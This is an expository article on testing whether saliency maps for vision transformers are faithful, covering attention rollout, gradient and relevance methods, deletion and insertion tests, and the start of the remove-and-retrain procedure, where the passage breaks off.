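# Testing whether saliency maps for vision transformers are faithful

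## Vision transformers, saliency maps and what faithfulness means

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or explanation map, scores each pixel or patch of an image by its influence on a classifier's prediction. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the image. People use these maps to look for faults in a model, for instance to check whether a network that recognises boats relies on the boat or on the water around it. This only works if the scores match what the model used, and a heat map can look convincing even when they don't. Faithfulness is the degree to which they match.

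The vision transformer is now one of the standard designs for image classifiers. Many older saliency methods came from work on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and keep a spatial layout through most of their layers. A vision transformer mixes information from distant parts of the image almost from the start, so methods that build their map from the spatial layout of a late layer need adapting. Methods that need only the gradient at the pixels, or that hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes, work with little change. Several newer methods apply only to transformers.

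### From patches to a prediction

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. The model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, a vector that represents that patch. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patch tokens. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the paper and a common choice in tests of saliency maps, each token has 768 entries.

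The model then puts one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the row, and adds to every token a learned position embedding that marks its place. The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer first applies self-attention. It computes three shorter vectors from every token (a query, a key and a value) and compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$. A function named softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and token $i$ receives the average of all the values under those weights:

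$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Each layer of ViT-Base runs this operation in 12 parallel "heads" with separate learned weights and combines their outputs. A small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token separately. Skip connections add the input of both the attention step and the MLP step to that step's output, so information already in a token carries forward.

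After the last layer a classification head reads the class token, and only the class token, and produces one score for each class.

This design makes it hard to draw a saliency map. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image. A few layers up, the token that began as the top left patch holds a blend of many patches, so its score is no longer clearly a score for that corner of the image. The final patch tokens have no effect on the prediction.

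### Maps from attention weights

Raw attention is the simplest recipe. It takes the attention matrix of the last layer, averages it over the heads and reads off the row of the class token:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h} A^{(L,k)}_{\mathrm{cls},\,j}$$

where $h$ is the number of heads and $L$ the last layer. The entry for the class token itself drops out, the other 196 numbers go back into the 14 by 14 grid, and interpolation stretches the grid to the size of the image. Most token-based methods finish in this way, which means that their smooth heat maps contain only 196 independent values.

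Since the tokens of the last layer are blends, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way of tracing attention back to the input. They worked on text and named the method attention rollout. It treats each attention weight as the share of information that passes from one token to another. To allow for the skip connection it mixes each head-averaged attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, and then it multiplies the layers together:

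$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \mathrm{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

A model with two layers and three tokens is enough to see the effect. Call the tokens $c$ (the class token), $p$ and $q$ (two patches). In layer 1, suppose that every token gives weight 0.2 to $c$, 0.6 to $p$ and 0.2 to $q$. In layer 2 the class token gives 0.2 to $c$, 0.2 to $p$ and 0.6 to $q$. Raw attention looks only at layer 2 and scores $q$ three times as high as $p$. Rollout first mixes in the identity:

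$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)}_{c} = (0.6,\; 0.1,\; 0.3)$$

The score of $p$ is then $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.35$, and that of $q$ is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$. The remaining 0.40 belongs to the class token and is left out of the map. The order has reversed because $q$ already contained a good deal of $p$ when the class token attended to it in layer 2, and because the class token had taken in more of $p$ than of $q$ directly in layer 1.

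Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout with a masking experiment on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout had almost no advantage there, and neither score matched the gradients well. Abnar and Zuidema warned that the method rests on many simplifying assumptions.

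Attention rollout uses only attention weights. A token can have a large weight but a value vector close to zero, so that it contributes almost nothing, and rollout would still count it in full. Rollout also leaves out the MLPs. *Token Transformation Matters* raises this objection to attention-based maps generally and proposes a correction that measures how much each token's length and direction change inside a layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the method but uses words such as "influence" only for the propagation encoded in the rollout matrices, not for what happens to the model's hidden states.

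Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because it multiplies attention matrices that depend only on the image and the weights. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are identical. Raw attention has the same property. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accepts this and still prefers rollout for its purposes, arguing that the attention matrices are part of the model's own routing and that rollout stays close to them. That is a reasonable argument when the goal is to learn where the class token got its content, but explaining why the model chose one label over another requires a method that takes the class into account.

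### Maps from gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to some quantity inside the model is the rate at which the score would change if that quantity changed slightly. Unlike rollout, the gradient depends on which class is being scored.

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional networks. It takes a stack of feature maps $A^k$ from late in the network (these are grids of activations, not attention matrices), weights each one by the average gradient $\alpha_k^c$ of the score for class $c$, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

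$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM can't use the output of a vision transformer's last layer, the obvious choice of feature map, because the classification head takes only the class token as input and the gradient is therefore zero for every patch. Two different workarounds are in use, and both are called Grad-CAM. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) uses the class token's row of the last attention matrix, which gives one small grid per attention head. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, uses the patch tokens as they enter the last layer, which gives one grid for each entry of the token vector. Two papers that report a "Grad-CAM" score for the same ViT may therefore have tested different maps.

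Integrated Gradients works on the pixels directly. A plain gradient describes only tiny changes, and a model that is already very sure of its answer may barely respond to those, even at pixels it depends on. The method therefore starts from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and collects the gradient along the way:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

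Here $F_c$ is the score for class $c$. The values add up exactly to $F_c(x) - F_c(x')$, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as completeness. The drawback is that the values depend on the baseline $x'$. If $x'$ is black, then any black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores zero, however much the model relies on it. This alone can leave the body of a black cat blank in the map.

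### Maps from relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. For a linear layer with weights $W$, inputs $x$ and outputs $z$ the rule is

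$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Apart from what $\varepsilon$ and any bias terms absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so every score is a share of the original output.

Chefer and colleagues showed in their 2020 paper how this breaks down in a transformer. A skip connection adds two vectors. If their entries at some position are 100 and −99, the sum is 1, and the rule splits one unit of relevance into 100 and −99. These shares add up to the right total but are absurdly large. Multiplying attention by values causes a different problem, because applying the rule to both factors distributes the relevance twice. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares after each of these operations to keep the totals in bounds.

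Their method, Transformer Attribution, does not read its map from relevance at the pixels. It collects the relevance $R^{(\ell)}$ of the attention weights in each layer, multiplies it by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and then combines the layers much as rollout does:

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)})^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

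The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the map is again the class token's row. The gradient makes the map depend on the class, whereas existing variants of LRP produced roughly the same map for every class in the paper's experiments. Some papers call this method TIBAV, from the initials of the paper's title, and others call it Chefer-LRP.

A few months later the same three researchers dropped the relevance step. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, wanted a rule that would also cover models that combine text with images, and one that is easier to program. Their Generic Attention Explainability uses the attention weight where the earlier method used its relevance, and builds up the map layer by layer from $R = I$:

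$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Since $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, this is the same kind of product as before, and on an ordinary vision transformer that substitution is the only difference between the two methods. This method is also called GAE, or Transformer-MM after its code repository. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the name Transformer-MM.

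Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the 2021 method can only attribute positively, so that no patch ever counts as evidence against the class. The earlier formula also discards negative products. Their own method carries signed relevance all the way back to the input. It also goes through a part of the network that some earlier versions of LRP skip. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains, those versions hold the attention weights fixed and send relevance through the values alone. Pixels that helped to decide where the attention went then get no credit for it. AttnLRP divides relevance at the product of attention and values, half to each factor, and continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$ the rule is

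$$R^{\mathrm{in}}_i = x_i\Big(R^{\mathrm{out}}_i - s_i \sum_j R^{\mathrm{out}}_j\Big)$$

This rule does not conserve relevance among the inputs. For inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. One unit of relevance on the first output becomes $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ on the first input and nothing on the second. The rest goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that a softmax over $N$ zeros returns $1/N$ everywhere, so the function contains something like a constant that no input should get credit for. They also found that maps were much noisier for vision transformers than for language models, and for vision they use the γ-rule, a variant of the linear rule that suppresses noise.

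### Maps from masking

A further group of methods ignores the inside of the model. They hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and watch the score. RISE does this with thousands of random masks $B_1, \dots, B_N$, each a pattern of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden), and gives pixel $p$ the score

$$S_p = \frac{\sum_{n} B_n(p)\, F_c(B_n \odot x)}{N\,\bar{b}}$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. In words, a pixel's score is roughly the average class score over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. LIME first divides the image into superpixels, connected regions of similar colour. It hides random sets of them, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. The fitted coefficients are the map.

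These methods work on any classifier and depend on the class by construction. They are slow because each mask requires a full pass through the network, whereas a gradient or relevance map needs about one backward pass. They also need a fill for the masked regions, such as grey or black, and the model may respond to the fill itself rather than to the missing content.

### Faithful, plausible and stable

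Vision research has adopted terms that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often confused the two, and argued that faithfulness needs its own definition and evaluation, independent of plausibility. They also wanted to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a flat verdict of "unfaithful" does little to help someone choose among imperfect methods.

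The boat example shows how plausibility differs from faithfulness. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a map that highlights the hull is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the waves looks like a mistake, but it is faithful and would show an engineer what is wrong with the model.

Wu and colleagues set two requirements for a faithful saliency map. Pixels with higher scores should influence the prediction more than pixels with lower scores, and the larger the gap between two groups' scores, the larger the gap in their influence should be. The second requirement is stricter, because a map can rank the patches correctly and still misrepresent how much more one matters than another.

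Some papers use "faithful" differently. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) begins from the same definition but treats stability as part of it. Its "Faithful ViTs" must satisfy two conditions for every small change to the input up to a fixed size: the $k$ highest-scoring entries of the attention vector stay mostly the same, and so does the distribution of predictions. Stability is useful, particularly if someone may be tampering with the images, but neither stability nor faithfulness implies the other. A method that drew the same blob in the middle of every picture would be perfectly stable but would carry no information about the model. If a small change to the image alters what the model relies on, a faithful map has to change too. Below, "faithful" refers only to the match between a map and what the model used.

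That match is hard to measure because nobody has a ground truth for which pixels the model used. Wu and colleagues and Nishankar and colleagues both start from this problem, though Nishankar and colleagues make an exception for synthetic images. Even with synthetic images, a trained model may have found some cue other than the parts the designer used to determine the correct label.

Anyone with a model's weights can recompute every number in its forward pass, but there is more than one reasonable way to use those numbers to divide a prediction among the pixels. For example, a model might answer "bicycle" whenever it finds at least one wheel. If an image shows two wheels, hiding one changes nothing, but hiding both makes the model drop that answer. A method that hides one region at a time will score both wheels at zero, while one that averages over many combinations will give each wheel a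 share. Both results are correct, because the two methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement must come from methods measuring different things, and some may come from methods that are wrong about the model, but the correlation alone cannot show how much comes from each.

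Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, in four main ways. Removal tests remove patches in the order the map ranks them and plot the model's score as it falls, which gives a deletion curve. Retraining tests remove the top-ranked pixels, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Randomisation tests scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the map changes. Localisation tests compare the map with the outline of the labelled object, or with the parts of the image that people judge important.

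## The removal view: take patches away and watch the prediction

A removal test checks whether removing the patches a saliency map ranks highest makes the class score fall quickly, and whether removing the lowest-ranked patches instead hardly changes it. Both should happen if the highest-ranked patches drove the prediction.

The best argument for removing patches is that it intervenes on the model that made the prediction. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone altered the feature from outside, from the association relative to some reference that most attribution methods compute. They class replacing absent features with reference values as a hard intervention. Removal measures how the prediction changes when the content is gone, whereas an attention weight is only a value read from inside the network and a gradient covers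 only tiny changes to the image.

The test also needs no human labels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes this point against the usual practice of comparing maps with boxes that people have drawn around objects. A box around a boat, for instance, would count against a faithful map of the classifier that relies on the water. The paper opens with a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, finds a cow. The photograph has no cow for a person to outline. The RISE map for "cow" highlights a black sheep, and a removal test can check that map by deleting the black sheep first and measuring how the cow score changes.

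*PhaseWin* (2026) applies the test to images that CLIP ViT-L/14 (a vision transformer trained to match images with captions) misclassifies. For each image, it scores one map for the class the model chose and another for the true class.

Cumulative removal also handles duplicated evidence better than hiding one region at a time. In the bicycle example, a cumulative test removes both wheels, and the score drops once the second is gone. The drop comes early if the map ranks both wheels at the top, but almost at the end if it ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom.

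### From flipped pixels to deletion curves

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) ran an early version of this test on handwritten digits, using 1,011 threes and 983 fours. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, they introduced LRP and tested its maps by flipping pixels. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped it. The score for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but declined only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

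Many of the top-scoring pixels were not part of the digit. The blank space on the left of a three is strong evidence that it is a three, since ink there would make it an eight. When Bach and colleagues flipped only blank pixels like these, the score for the correct digit still fell fast. For this reason, they decided against judging maps by object outlines, which would have marked LRP down for a correct result. They also foresaw a difficulty with photographs, where no pixel has a natural opposite. For example, a grey box won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur, though it may hide a flower.

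Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, moved the test to photographs. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, reasoning that a region is relevant if replacing it in any arbitrary way lowers the score. They removed 100 squares per image, about 16% of its area, and repeated the random fill ten times on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Removing squares in the order ranked by LRP lowered the score more than using the rankings from plain gradients or deconvolution, an older method that runs the filters of a convolutional network in reverse. On one dataset of scene photographs, the gradient ranking lowered the score less than a random order did.

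RISE gave the test its two common forms. Deletion starts from the real image and removes the most important pixels first, while insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues set the removed pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because an oval region on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of fill also changes how methods rank on a vision transformer.

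On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM had 0.123 and 0.677. The deletion test somewhat favors RISE, which builds its map in much the same way, by blacking out parts of the image.

### How to run the test

A deletion run on one image has five steps.

1. Compute the map for the chosen class and rank the patches or pixels by their scores.
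2. Run the model on the intact image and record its probability for that class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patch, or the highest-ranked batch of pixels, with the baseline value. Run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat with the next in the ranking until nothing of the image remains.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction removed, compute the area under the curve, and average the areas over many images.

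Let $x$ be the image, $x'$ the image made of fill, and $T_k$ a mask with ones on everything removed or added in the first $k$ steps. The altered images are

$$x^{\mathrm{del}}_k = x \odot (1 - T_k) + x' \odot T_k, \qquad x^{\mathrm{ins}}_k = x \odot T_k + x' \odot (1 - T_k)$$

If $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $L$ steps, the area by the trapezoid rule is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

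A good saliency map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the plain average of $p_1$ to $p_L$. The two rules differ by $(p_0 - p_L)/2L$, which is negligible over 196 steps but not over ten.

Samek and colleagues used the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which measures how far the score has fallen on average:

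$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} (p_0 - p_k)$$

They then averaged this over all images. Here a high value is good, provided that the most important regions go first.

The log-odds score follows the same removal steps on a logarithmic scale. In a common form it averages

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_0}$$

over images and steps, so despite its name it compares probabilities, not odds. Lower is better. A fall from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, and the score therefore gives a lot of weight to the end of the run, when the model has little left to go on.

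Some papers plot accuracy instead of probability. Wu and colleagues, who remove pixels in steps of 10%, use accuracy for the area and the predicted label's probability for AOPC. If the probability of the right class drops from 0.9 to 0.5, AOPC changes considerably, but accuracy changes only if another class overtakes the right one.

### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives its class a probability of 0.9. One run removes the patches from most to least important, and another removes them in the reverse order.

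| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. The most-important-first area is

$$0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.3375$$

and the least-important-first area is

$$0.25 \times (0.45 + 0.85 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.6$$

The difference between them rewards a map for being right at both ends of its ranking:

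$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most first}} = 0.6 - 0.3375 = 0.2625$$

A map with the reverse ranking would score −0.2625. The AOPC of the most-important-first run is $(0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9)/5 = 0.54$.

The second row of the table is also an insertion curve read backwards. One least-important-first step leaves the top three patches and covers the fourth with the fill. Three insertion steps produce the same image if both tests use the same fill, so the insertion area must then equal the least-important-first area, here 0.6. RISE uses a blur for one test and a constant for the other, so the two areas can differ.

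Four patches can be present or absent in only 16 combinations, so we can test them all and find the best possible ranking. An image with 196 patches has $2^{196}$ combinations, which is too many to test, so we don't know the lowest possible deletion area for a given photograph. A deletion area of 0.16 therefore means little unless we compare it with the areas of other maps on the same model and images.

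The areas also don't depend on the sizes of the scores. Doubling every score, or squaring every positive one, leaves the ranking and the curves unchanged. Removing patches in order can therefore test only the weaker of the two requirements that Wu and colleagues set for a faithful map. It can't show whether a patch with twice the score has roughly twice the influence.

### Why one order is not enough

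Deletion and insertion often favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes this to the starting image. A deletion run starts from the real image, so a map does well if it picks out the few regions whose removal lowers the score most. An insertion run starts from a blank image, where secondary evidence also helps restore the score, so a more spread-out map does better. When the paper's own attribution method was run on finer grids, the maps became sharper and the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favours deletion because the early steps of a deletion run stay close to a natural image.

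Removing the most important patches first can also miss flaws in a saliency map. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a new method with Generic Attention Explainability, which assigns positive scores to the background and to objects of competing classes. As long as those scores are lower than the target object's, both methods rank the target first. By the time the test removes a competing object, such as a zebra in an image that the model has to classify as something else, the model's score for the target class has already collapsed, so there is little left to measure. The two methods scored almost the same with this removal order.

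The new method gives the zebra a negative score, so a least-important-first run removes it at the start, taking away evidence against the target class while the target is still visible. The new method was clearly better when patches were removed in this order. Reporting only deletion results would have hidden this difference.

### Results on vision transformers

Chefer and colleagues brought removal tests to vision transformers in their 2020 paper. They gradually masked pixels in ImageNet validation images, tracked ViT-Base's accuracy, and measured the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels removed. They call removing the most important pixels first "positive perturbation" and removing the least important first "negative perturbation". The table below gives both areas, in percent, for maps of the predicted class, and the last column gives the difference between them.

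| Method | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |

Partial LRP uses relevance to weigh attention heads but does not carry it back to the input. With LRP, accuracy fell at nearly the same rate whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked patches were removed first, so the ranking held almost no information about which patches mattered to the prediction. Rollout came second even though it ignores the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one labelled object, and on those a map of where the class token got its content may work nearly as well as a map that explains the label.

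Chefer and colleagues also used the test on a reduced version of their own method, Transformer Attribution. With only the last layer's relevance and gradients, it still had a difference of 34.42, better than every other method in the table. They concluded that most of the gain came from combining relevance with gradients, and less from tracing attention through all the layers. This kind of comparison is one of the better uses of a removal test, because only one part of the method changes while the model, images and fill stay fixed.

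Those numbers are now mostly of historical interest, since newer methods have outperformed Transformer Attribution in the papers that introduced them. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, designed one of these methods, BiCAM, to keep negative scores, so that a map shows evidence both for and against a class. It combines attention, values and gradients in the later two thirds of the layers. They tested it on ViT-B/16 by setting the 196 patches to zero one at a time, in both orders, and they call the difference between the two areas "Faithfulness". The row they label LRP is Transformer Attribution, and AGCAM is an earlier method that weights attention by class-specific gradients.

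| Method | ImageNet, most first | ImageNet, least first | ImageNet, difference | VOC, difference | COCO, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.2053 | 0.4739 | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| LRP | 0.1736 | 0.5140 | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AGCAM | 0.1607 | 0.5298 | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.1654 | 0.5478 | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

Rollout falls much further behind on VOC and COCO, which contain scenes with several kinds of object, as one would expect from a method that produces the same map for every class. On ImageNet, BiCAM's lead comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the patches whose removal hurts the prediction most. This fits the zebra case, because negative scores mainly improve the bottom of a ranking.

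Su and Luo chose settings for BiCAM that made its maps overlap better with the outlines of the objects, although other settings had better removal scores. On VOC, the published version uses eight of the twelve layers and has a difference of 0.4626. Using all twelve layers raised the difference to 0.4746, and using softer attention weights raised it to 0.4900, but both changes reduced the overlap. If removal is the right measure of faithfulness, Su and Luo gave up some faithfulness for better overlap.

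*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) computes a saliency map by treating the transformer as a linear operation whose weights depend on the image. It keeps the part of the gradient that describes this operation, drops the part that describes how the weights would change, and averages over 50 slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The map has a score for each pixel instead of each patch.

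Their test has the name "pixel deletion", but it sets the least important pixels to zero first, so a flat curve is good. In RISE's deletion test a steep curve is good, and a reader who skips the caption could easily get the result backwards. Wróbel and colleagues present these results only as curves:

| Model | DAVE's deletion curve, least important first |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | flattest of the methods compared |
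| DeiT-III-B/16 | flattest of the methods compared |
| DeiT-B/16 | among the flattest |
| B-cos-ViT-B/16 | among the flattest, and competitive with the model's built-in explanation |

DeiT and DeiT-III are vision transformers trained with other recipes, and B-cos networks have modified layers whose weights are meant to serve as an explanation. The curves are good evidence that DAVE's lowest-ranked pixels are dispensable. They give much less information about the order of the top-ranked pixels, which stay in place until late in the run. Removing the top-ranked pixels first would test that order directly.

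### Comparing maps and comparing models

Removal areas are safest for comparing several maps on one model, because across models they also reflect differences in confidence. In the RISE paper, every method had higher insertion and deletion areas on ResNet50 than on VGG16, an older network. A higher insertion area is better but a higher deletion area is worse, so better maps alone can't explain both increases. More likely, ResNet50 gave higher probabilities throughout, which raises both curves.

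*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* has this problem. It reports that rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, had less than half the deletion area of either of two families of convolutional networks. The transformer's score was close to chance once 40% of the pixels were removed. The paper interprets this as a sign that rollout concentrates on a compact set of relevant pixels. That may be right, but the score would fall just as steeply if ViT-Tiny were more sensitive to blanked pixels, whatever their rank. Deleting pixels in random order on each model would help distinguish these explanations.

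*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) includes such a control in a study of pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. It scores Transformer Attribution on 2,000 images and subtracts the score of a random map for the same image. The insertion gain over random was 0.20 for the original vision transformer and 0.32 for a fine-tuned copy. The attribution method was the same, so the change in weights alone raised its score by more than half. The paper also divides each area by the model's confidence on the intact image. For pruned models trained to imitate the original, the gain over random rose while this adjusted insertion area fell. A claim that one model is easier to explain than another can thus depend on which correction a researcher applies.

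### Who does the scoring

*Sparse but Not Simpler* is also unusual in that it tests a method somebody else invented and doesn't propose a rival. Most removal scores come from the people who proposed the winning method. This has been true from the start. All five researchers behind the 2015 test on photographs had also helped to develop LRP, which won. Samek and colleagues argued that the test did not favour LRP, because it assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance and doesn't use LRP's conservation rule. That is a fair defence of the test itself, but it doesn't cover the choice of competitors, their settings, the fill or the size of the squares.

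RISE, Transformer Attribution, BiCAM and DAVE all did best, or close to it, in their inventors' own removal tests. *FocusViT* also reports better faithfulness than existing methods, and it uses faithfulness on validation data to choose which layers enter its maps. This doesn't make the results wrong, but inventors know how to get the most out of their own method and may run the others with default settings. Even the same competitor's score can vary from paper to paper. Chefer and colleagues reported a least-important-first area of 41.5% for Grad-CAM on ViT-Base. Schinagl and colleagues measured 57.9% on ViT-B/16, averaged over three kinds of fill. They cite Chefer and colleagues for this test, so a reader might expect the numbers to be comparable.

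Schinagl and colleagues train on the score as well as reporting it. Their method, AHA, is a separate neural network that produces the map from an image in one pass. They train it to achieve a low deletion area and a high insertion area on the classifier. Hard ranking gives no useful gradient for this training, because a tiny change in a region's score either leaves the order unchanged or makes two regions swap places. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking, in which each region partly occupies several neighbouring ranks.

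On ViT-B/16, the one-pass version of AHA reached a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611. Three further training steps on each test image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649. TIS, which drops sets of tokens and measures the effect on the output, reached 0.142 and 0.638 without any training on the score, so it beat one-pass AHA on insertion.

This is a sensible thing to optimise if a faithful map is defined as one that predicts the effects of removal. But an optimiser may also lower the score in ways that have nothing to do with the content of the image. Schinagl and colleagues ranked square regions between 8 and 32 pixels wide and varied the grid at random, because ranking single pixels would have let AHA exploit fine patterns that the classifier happens to be sensitive to. They also checked AHA with other measures and describe deletion and insertion as proxies that depend on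 the fill. Some of the sharp outlines in AHA's maps may come from its own image encoder, the large pretrained network DINOv3, rather than from anything the classifier used. These outlines could improve AHA's deletion score in either case, since cutting cleanly around an object removes more of it per pixel.

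## The retraining view: remove, retrain, then measure

If blanking the highest-ranked pixels lowers the score of a network trained on intact photographs, the cause may be the missing content or the network's lack of training on images with grey holes. A deletion curve can't separate the two. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new model on the blanked images. Because the new model is trained on images with holes, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information.

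"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" measured how much unfamiliar input lowers accuracy, using ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of ImageNet images correctly. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the mean colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of what a classifier needs, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

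Hooker and colleagues showed how measuring accuracy without retraining can mislead, using a small artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They took the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 useless features first, and removed features from a linear model's input in that order. Accuracy soon fell when the model was not retrained, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed flat until all 12 useless features were gone.

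### How ROAR works

The full procedure, remove and retrain or ROAR, has five steps.

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
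4. Repeat the training (Hooker and colleagues did so five times) and average the results.
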